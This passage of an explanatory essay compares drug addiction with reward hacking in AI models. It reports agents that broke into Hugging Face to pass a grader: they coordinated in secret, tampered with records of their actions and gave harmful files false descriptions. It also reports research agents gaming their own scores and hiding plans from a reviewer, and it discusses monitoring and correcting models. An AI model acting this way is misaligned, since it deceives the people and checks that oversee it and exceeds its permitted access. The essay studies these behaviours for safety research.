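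These figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. According to OpenAI, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag because of their reasoning about the grader, so the disagreement is probably about emphasis.

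Later evidence makes it likely that many of the agents considered their work cheating, although Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they may not have. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. One agent that continued reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

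A reader commenting on Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence offers a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This fits much of the evidence if completing the task means getting a passing score, since the instructions allowed no route except the intended flaw.

It fits less well with the agents that volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but might help the others learn about the scorer. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early and so had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it thinks this cooperation spread to settings where it had not provided the tool.

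### Whether the attack changed the model

Scores from these runs probably did not change any parameters. OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which normally leave a model's parameters fixed, and it deactivated the research model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so they do not independently confirm that the parameters stayed fixed.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asks Cotra why agents would care so much about a test that could not update them. Cotra answers that a model that tried hard only during training would be useless, so its developer would keep training until the model tried hard everywhere. The agents' persistence is therefore weak evidence that they expected a reward. By contrast, Olds's first lever-pressing rat soon gave up once the current stopped.

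Earlier training had rewarded some of what the agents did in July. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a high score, so the training update reinforced the copying. OpenAI also found that, during one of the training runs behind the research model, the model increasingly probed its surroundings in ways the task did not allow. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

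Patel suggests that such training might give an agent a taste for going online, like a nicotine addict's for cigarettes, or might produce an agent that deliberately tries to fool a scorer. Cotra sees both in the agents' behavior in July. Their eagerness to use message boards looks like a habit that training had strengthened. But nothing like the whole attack had happened before, so training could not have rewarded it, and the agents had to plan it.

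That makes the attack a poor match for compulsive drug use. The agents had the right answer but kept taking risks for days because they thought the answer alone would fail. Continuing made sense given what they believed, even though it looks compulsive because the risks gained them nothing. By contrast, someone who keeps using cocaine after losing his job over it usually knows the harm it does.

### Does addiction limit the harm it causes?

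In *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that people's cognitive abilities tend to decline as addiction progresses, which limits how much harm they can do. They argue that AI has no such limit by default, which should make it more dangerous. Mir-Montazeri has treated addicted patients as a doctor on a psychiatric ward.

They give no measurements of the decline. Vonmoos, Hulka and colleagues (2014) measured it in *Cognitive impairment in cocaine users is drug-induced but partially reversible*, a one-year study of 57 cocaine users and 48 people who did not use stimulants. They tested attention, memory and planning, and used hair samples to measure cocaine use. Users who took substantially more cocaine over the year got slightly worse, mainly in working memory. Those who cut down improved slightly, and those who stopped did about as well as the comparison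 group by the end. Working memory recovered less well in people who had started using cocaine young.

This supports the claim that cocaine impairs thinking, although people who cut down may also have been sleeping better or drinking less. But the changes were small, and a slightly worse working memory would not stop the man who uses cocaine every day from spending the rent money or lying to his sister about it.

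Many people also function well despite an addiction. Moss, Chen and Yi (2007), in *Subtypes of alcohol dependence in a nationally representative sample*, sorted Americans with alcohol dependence into five groups. About a fifth belonged to a "functional" group, typically middle-aged people with steady jobs and families. This result may not apply to cocaine, and a survey at one point in time does not show how long people stay in that group. But such a large group would be surprising if impairment reliably limited addiction.

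Other limits probably matter more. Drugs cost money, intoxication takes time, and the body can tolerate only so much of a drug. Family and friends also stop helping. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe a composite patient, Dave, whose parents repeatedly let him sleep on their couch, and each time he disappears with anything he can carry. He can do this only while they trust him.

The July agents also faced limits, but these came from outside. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some external process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

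As the attack went on, the agents became more able as a group because they shared tools and discoveries. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner note that people with addictions don't usually try to improve their own thinking. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning Sol classified, 66 expressed an interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login credentials beyond any immediate use for their own task.

In early experiments with altering their records, several agents seem to have crashed their own virtual machines or lost the ability to run commands. This is the closest the incident came to the impairment that drugs cause, but the damage ended with the run, whereas a person who damages his memory has to go on using the same brain. The model's parameters were unharmed, and other agents could read about the failure and avoid repeating it.

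### Does chasing reward make a model more capable?

Training normally makes a model more capable by rewarding it, so a model that chased reward might become more capable as its habit grew, while a drug user would become less capable.

Whether this happens depends on what earns the reward. The agent that copied the software library had an incentive to get better at finding hidden files, but not at writing libraries. The language models that graded their own summaries had little incentive to write better ones. In both cases, training improves the model's ability to get the score, and any gain in useful ability must come from tasks where cheating doesn't work. Frontier models train on many such tasks, so their general abilities usually keep rising even if they also learn to cheat.

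Drug users can also get better at pursuing the drug. A man's working memory may get worse even as he learns where to buy cocaine cheaply and which relatives will lend him money. So the main difference is that drug use tends to lower general ability, while further training tends to raise it.

### Do more capable models exploit flawed rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. More capable learners often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the measure the designers cared about. In one simulation, a car had to join a busy highway, and the flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller neural networks merged the car into traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway moving fast. In some cases behavior changed abruptly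 as learners became more capable, so tests on weaker learners gave little warning.

These systems were far simpler than language models, whose cheating rates on coding tests show no consistent link with ability.

There is better evidence that hacks have become more ambitious. Cotra says a typical hack a year before the attack, such as finding and editing a file of tests, took minutes. The most ambitious cases in METR's May 2026 risk report lasted hours. The July projects lasted days, and some might have needed weeks to succeed. OpenAI also says hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable, although most are still simple shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. These trends span different models and tests, so larger computing budgets or harder tasks could explain part of them.

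In the July runs, agents using the same model were more likely to find and use the message board when they had a larger budget for reasoning. The same parameters can therefore produce more cheating when the model has longer to work. But an agent that works longer also has more chances to come across the board, so the result doesn't show that better reasoning makes a model more willing to cheat.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that models can become less likely to attempt a hack without losing the ability to carry one out. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Greater ability makes an elaborate hack possible, but whether a model attempts one seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions.

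In a footnote, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that developers could give AI the limit it lacks by reducing a system's computing power as it accumulates reward. This would slow a system that had cheated, but it would also slow one that had earned its reward honestly. A developer who could tell them apart could stop rewarding the cheating instead.

### Deception by patients and by agents

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also argue that addiction shows how deception can arise from an ordinary conflict of goals. Suppose the man who uses cocaine needs money from his sister. She wants him to stop and won't give him money if she thinks he will spend it on the drug, so he tells her it is for the rent. He needn't enjoy lying or tend to lie in general. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say that people with addictions seem to lie only when they can gain something by it.

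The July agents similarly needed a passing score from a grader, and they thought it would fail them if it detected how they had got the flag. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent made a command appear to do something it had not done, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

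The agents almost always targeted the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. The clearest were a few harmful files that agents sent to Hugging Face with bland, false descriptions. The investigators relied on Sol to search the transcripts and found that its judgments tended to favor the agents, so they may have missed worse cases.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner concede that their parallel has weak points. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of deception by AI, and people commonly manage others' beliefs even when they aren't addicted. The parallel also fits badly with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals, and plans to stop once that threat has passed. The man's sister may want him to change, but she can't rewrite his brain if he admits that he still uses cocaine.

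The examples also come from a psychiatric ward, where doctors see people with severe addictions. People in Moss and colleagues' functional group may have less need to lie, since they can pay for their own alcohol.

The July agents planned more openly than these patients. Mir-Montazeri learned to pay little attention to what addicted patients told her and to watch what they did. The agents wrote in their chains of thought, which OpenAI could read, that they planned to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these evaluations.

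Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but not that of their reasoning. One explanation they suggest is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look there. If so, a developer who penalised bad plans in the reasoning could teach a model to stop writing them down without teaching it to stop cheating.

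## Heroin users who quit, and models that are retrained

Most of the US soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam stopped using it when they came home. Their recovery surprised doctors, who considered heroin addiction nearly incurable. National surveys have since found that most people who become addicted to a drug eventually stop. But nobody can return a drug user's brain to its state before the first dose, whereas a developer can restore a model's earlier parameters if someone saved a copy.

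### Robins's study of Vietnam veterans

In 1971 two US congressmen came back from Vietnam claiming that 10 to 15 per cent of servicemen were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's new adviser on drugs, Jerome Jaffe, had the military test soldiers' urine before they flew home. Those who tested positive for opiates had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks, but they faced no other punishment. Jaffe also asked the epidemiologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

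*Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes Robins’s method. Her team drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971, and a second sample of 450 who had tested positive that month. Interviewers reached 95 per cent of the men 8 to 12 months after their return, and 92 per cent gave a urine sample. The urine results generally matched what the men said.

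| What veterans reported | Share of veterans |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had opiate withdrawal symptoms for two days or more in Vietnam | about 20% |
| Used any heroin after coming home | 10% |
| Used it more than weekly for over a month after coming home | 2% |
| Became addicted again after coming home | just under 1% |

The last figure is a share of all veterans, including those who never used heroin. Among the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, the share is about 5 per cent, the figure that *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* takes from Robins.

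Earlier US studies had found that more than 90 per cent of treated heroin users relapsed within a year. That figure is not directly comparable with Robins's 5 per cent, though people often compare them, because the earlier studies counted any return to heroin and Robins counted only renewed addiction. If every veteran who used heroin at home had been addicted in Vietnam, about half of the addicted men used it again at least once. That is still far below 90 per cent, and most of those who used it again did not become addicted again.

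### Why the veterans stopped

*Bridging the Gap* treats Robins's study as evidence that addiction is partly voluntary. Others dismissed the study as a fluke of one war, and Robins was still complaining about that in 1993. Hall and Weier think the change in circumstances explains most of the quitting. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90 per cent pure and cost about $6 a day, and most users smoked it. In the United States a $20 bag was about 10 per cent pure, which made injecting the most efficient way to use it, but few of the men had ever injected.

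Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get at home. They stayed away from it because they feared addiction, illness or arrest, and because their families and friends strongly disapproved.

Their use of other drugs supports this explanation. They kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates, so they had not lost interest in drugs in general. They also drank more. Many soldiers in Vietnam had been too young to drink legally, and the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Some heavy drinkers seem to have used heroin there instead and returned to alcohol at home. Three years later, more than a third of the veterans had a serious alcohol problem, and the men who had used heroin were especially likely to have one.

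The two explanations are compatible, since a man who gives up heroin because it has become expensive and his mother would be horrified is responding to reasons. The study is evidence against the idea that becoming dependent on heroin usually means a lifetime of compulsive use. It is less informative about severe addiction, because most of the soldiers who used heroin did not use it every day and had used it for less than a year. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. Like the rats that met all three criteria for addiction, these men were a minority of those exposed.

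### How many people recover

The Vietnam veterans' recovery is less unusual than it seems. According to *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, two large US surveys found that 77 and 86 per cent of people who said they had once been addicted to drugs or alcohol had been free of the problem for the past year. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse estimates that 40 to 60 per cent of treated patients relapse. Patients are more likely than other users to also have a psychiatric disorder, and clinicians seldom meet people who quit on their own.

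In a 2024 survey by SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, 31.7 million adults said they had at some point had a problem with alcohol or drugs. A similar share of them, 74.3 per cent, considered themselves recovered or in recovery (SAMHSA, 2025). This measure is generous, because people classify themselves and "in recovery" can include someone who stopped last week.

Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, or cocaine*, estimated how long dependence lasts. *Addiction and Choice* fits curves to their results and finds that roughly the same proportion of dependent people quits each year. The share still dependent after *t* years is then

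2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life, the time it takes half of them to quit. Survey estimates put the half-life at about four years for cocaine and 16 for alcohol, which gives:

| Years since dependence began | Still dependent on cocaine | Still dependent on alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 84% |
| 8 | 25% | 71% |
| 16 | 6% | 50% |

A constant rate of quitting is hard to reconcile with Redish's 2004 model. If every dose makes cocaine more valuable to the user, quitting should get harder with each year of use, and the yearly rate should fall. The rate should also fall if some people are more vulnerable to addiction, because the others would quit first. Something may offset both effects, such as people having more to lose from using cocaine as they take on jobs and children.

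These surveys miss some of the worst outcomes because they exclude people who have died, and SAMHSA's also excludes people in institutions such as prisons. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* describes a study that followed 581 people whom California had committed to treatment between 1962 and 1964. They had high rates of death and continued opioid use. Of those still living 33 years later, 56 per cent gave urine samples free of opioids.

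### Paying people to stay off drugs

Contingency management gives patients money or vouchers for staying off a drug, usually after a urine test confirms it. In 1991 Higgins and colleagues offered cocaine users cash for abstinence, along with education about drugs and their effects. *Bridging the Gap* reports that these patients stayed off drugs significantly longer than patients in a twelve-step programme, the approach that Alcoholics Anonymous uses. Because the cash came with education, the comparison doesn't show how much the cash contributed.

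Payment gives the patient a competing reward, much as sweet water did for Lenoir and colleagues' rats, but it doesn't change the effect of cocaine. The equivalent for a coding model would be a training bonus for honest repairs while the ten lines still earned full marks. Honest repairs would then have the advantage in any group that contained some. But a developer who can identify honest repairs reliably enough to give them a bonus can usually stop rewarding the cheats, whereas a clinic can't stop cocaine from acting on dopamine whenever a patient takes it.

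### Why an old habit comes back

When a lever stops delivering rewards, an animal gradually stops pressing it, which psychologists call extinction. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, extinction erases what the animal learned. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's learned value falls from 1 to about 0.02 after 36 unrewarded presses. Moving the learner to a different room would then make no difference.

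A real rat that learned to press a lever in one room and stopped in another will often start again when it returns to the first. Redish and colleagues argued in 2007 that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old learning in place. In their model, when expected rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, the animal treats its situation as a new one. The lever has a value of 0 in the new situation but keeps its value of 1 in the original. If anything makes the animal classify its surroundings as the original situation, the old value returns and the animal presses again.

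This would explain why a drug user's craving can return when he passes the place where he used to buy cocaine. During a month in a clinic, he may have learned only that cocaine isn't available there. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner list other triggers for relapse, including stress and a single dose of the drug.

This may also help explain the veterans' recovery. They had learned to use heroin among other soldiers in Vietnam, and they came home to surroundings they had never associated with it. Most patients, by contrast, return from treatment to the streets where they used to buy. Robins's study can't separate the effect of surroundings from the effects of price and purity, because all three changed when the soldiers came home.

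### What a developer can undo

Training a model further after it has learned to cheat resembles extinction. The new training changes the model's behaviour in the situations it covers, but the old behaviour may survive elsewhere, as it did after the chat training in Anthropic's experiment. The old behaviour can also return in models trained with inoculation prompting.

Fixing the grader is usually the developer's first step. In the delivery-date example, the developer could generate fresh test dates for every attempt, so that ten stored answers no longer pass. If seven attempts in a group of eight still add the ten lines and one repairs the program, the repair gets an advantage of +2.65 and each cheat gets −0.38. Training then favours the repair, but a model that cheats on every attempt still learns nothing.

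Developers can remove the cheating by restoring a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters saved earlier in training. Suppose a developer saves one every 1,000 steps, the model first cheats at step 6,200, and somebody notices at step 9,000. The developer can load the copy from step 6,000, repair the grader and continue from there. This erases everything the model learned over the next 3,000 steps, including the cheating, whereas even a recovered drug user keeps some memory of the drug.

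To undo the problem, a developer has to restore a copy of the model from before it began, and it may be hard to tell when that was. Even a copy from before reinforcement learning may have been trained on text about ways to cheat, so it can learn the same trick again if the grader still rewards it. When one model's output becomes training data for the next, as with the goblins in ChatGPT, restoring one model doesn't fix the others. If the developer has published the parameters, other people still have their copies.

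The developer may instead want to remove only the episodes that taught the cheat. In reinforcement learning, the developer can do this cleanly by returning to a checkpoint from before the first cheat and running the training again without those episodes. Reversing only the updates from those episodes isn't enough, because later updates started from the parameters they had changed, and the model wrote its later attempts after the cheat had changed it. If the model learns by imitation, the developer can more simply delete the bad examples and train a fresh copy on the rest. *School of Reward Hacks* suggests that this works, because models trained on similar examples without the cheating did not develop the wider misconduct.

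Developers can also retrain a model to find out what caused the cheating, by changing one thing, such as the tests, and comparing the two models. A clinician can't make the same comparison, because a patient can't relive their youth without cocaine. The main obstacle for developers is that retraining a frontier model could take months and an enormous amount of computing.

### Repairs that AI agents found

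In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, out of existing models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

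For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. Anthropic reports that 26 to 96 per cent of the gap was closed across the ten kinds of misbehaviour.

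The agents worked on reward hacking in Qwen3.5-2B, a small model. One test measured whether the model would tamper with the rubric for marking its own work. Another, which the agents never saw, used text adventures in which the model had to choose between reward and ethical behaviour. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so a fix that a model learns in one setting can be limited to that setting, as extinction is.

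After the repair for reward hacking, the model's score on a set of maths problems fell by 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, their check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. With so few questions, part of the 10-point drop may be due to chance.

They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which would be the closest equivalent to following a patient after discharge. All of their methods train an existing model further instead of restoring an earlier copy, so relapse is a real possibility.

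In a larger experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Their best method used about 2,400 training examples. After 60 hours they had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. These percentages combine all ten kinds of misbehaviour, so they are weak evidence about reward hacking in particular.

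The agents sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score through random variation. In others, agents built training data that mimicked a test's format, or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result. But any repair needs a measure of success, and a learner may find a new way to exploit it. Penalising visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide them.

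### Five treatments and their counterparts

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest an AI counterpart for each of the main treatments for addiction. They offer these as ideas to explore and warn that addicts' human traits may make them a misleading model for AI. The suggestions are most useful where the treatment and its counterpart work by the same mechanism.

Naltrexone, an anti-craving drug, blocks the receptors through which opioids cause euphoria. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare this to finding and editing a model's internal source of motivation. Repairing the grader seems a better match, since the learner can also act as before but no longer gets the reward. The match holds only during training, because a deployed model receives no reward. Acamprosate, which seems to reduce craving itself, has no clear counterpart, since nobody has shown that models crave anything.

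Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids that cause less euphoria than heroin and make a later dose of heroin less effective. *Real-world effectiveness of medication-assisted treatment and psychotherapy for opioid use disorder* reports that patients on methadone entered remission at 2.5 times the rate of untreated patients, and patients on buprenorphine at 2.33 times. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people who got treatment and those who didn't. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner wonder whether an AI with a harmful goal might accept a less harmful substitute. A substitute wouldn't work the same way for the coding model, which has no withdrawal symptoms when it stops adding the ten lines. Models in ImpossibleBench cheated less when they could ask a human for help, but not because this satisfied a need.

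In one form of motivational interviewing, a patient picks cards naming the values that matter most to them, such as love or honesty, and explains why. These values eventually conflict with the drug use. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner concede that giving an AI such values is essentially the alignment problem. Getting a model to state good values is easy but achieves little, as METR found when o3 disavowed cheating and still cheated. Some of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study come closer. To reduce sycophancy, the agents nearly always trained the model on non-sycophantic answers they had drawn out of it. Like the interview, this builds on something already present, but the training software changes the model directly, while the patient still has to act on their own reasons.

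Group therapy gives patients role models and peers who hold them to account without judging them as harshly as relatives might. The proposed counterpart for AIs is a group that watch one another for misbehaviour. This would work only if most of them behaved well, and it is closer to a urine test than to a support group, because it detects lapses but gives members no reason to avoid them. A group can also fail, as when some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had doubts but carried on because their peers did. A drug user might do the same among friends who use.

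Prevention carries over best from addiction to reward hacking. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner recommend limiting access to drugs, and for AI they propose building systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, or something close to them. A simpler option is to fix the grader before training begins. Training can't reinforce a cheat that never passes, just as heroin can't reinforce its own use in a person who never takes it. Easy access makes both problems worse. A third of the soldiers Robins studied used heroin when it was cheap, pure and smokable, and models cheat more when they can see the tests.

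### Who wants the change

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner consider self-motivation absolutely essential to recovery. Many patients do want to stop, and Ainslie's cocaine user wants to on most days of the week. But records from 1943 at the US public hospital for addiction in Lexington, Kentucky, show that voluntary patients did worse than those on probation or parole. Six months after discharge, 13 per cent of voluntary patients were abstinent, compared with 27 per cent of those on probation and 31 per cent of those on parole. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* notes that most of the voluntary patients had left before finishing treatment. Those on probation or parole probably had more to lose by leaving or relapsing, so outside pressure may have kept them trying when their own motivation would not have.

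Outside pressure matters partly because many users see no need for help. In a 2024 US survey, about 95 per cent of adults with an untreated substance use disorder had not sought treatment and did not think they should.

A model's wishes, if it has any, matter little when developers correct it. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that editing an AI's motives would require its cooperation or tight restrictions on what it can do. But Chen and colleagues needed no cooperation to retrain their models, and the developer of the coding model can load an old checkpoint without asking the model. That could change with agents that can interfere with correction, such as the simulated agent in an example from Everitt and colleagues, which avoids its user so it can keep collecting rocks.

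For now, correcting the model depends on the developer, who may also be reluctant, because a model that passes every test looks good in a product announcement and repairing the grader may lower the model's score. The man's sister can plead with him to stop using cocaine. The customers who get the wrong delivery dates can complain or go elsewhere, but they can't retrain the model.
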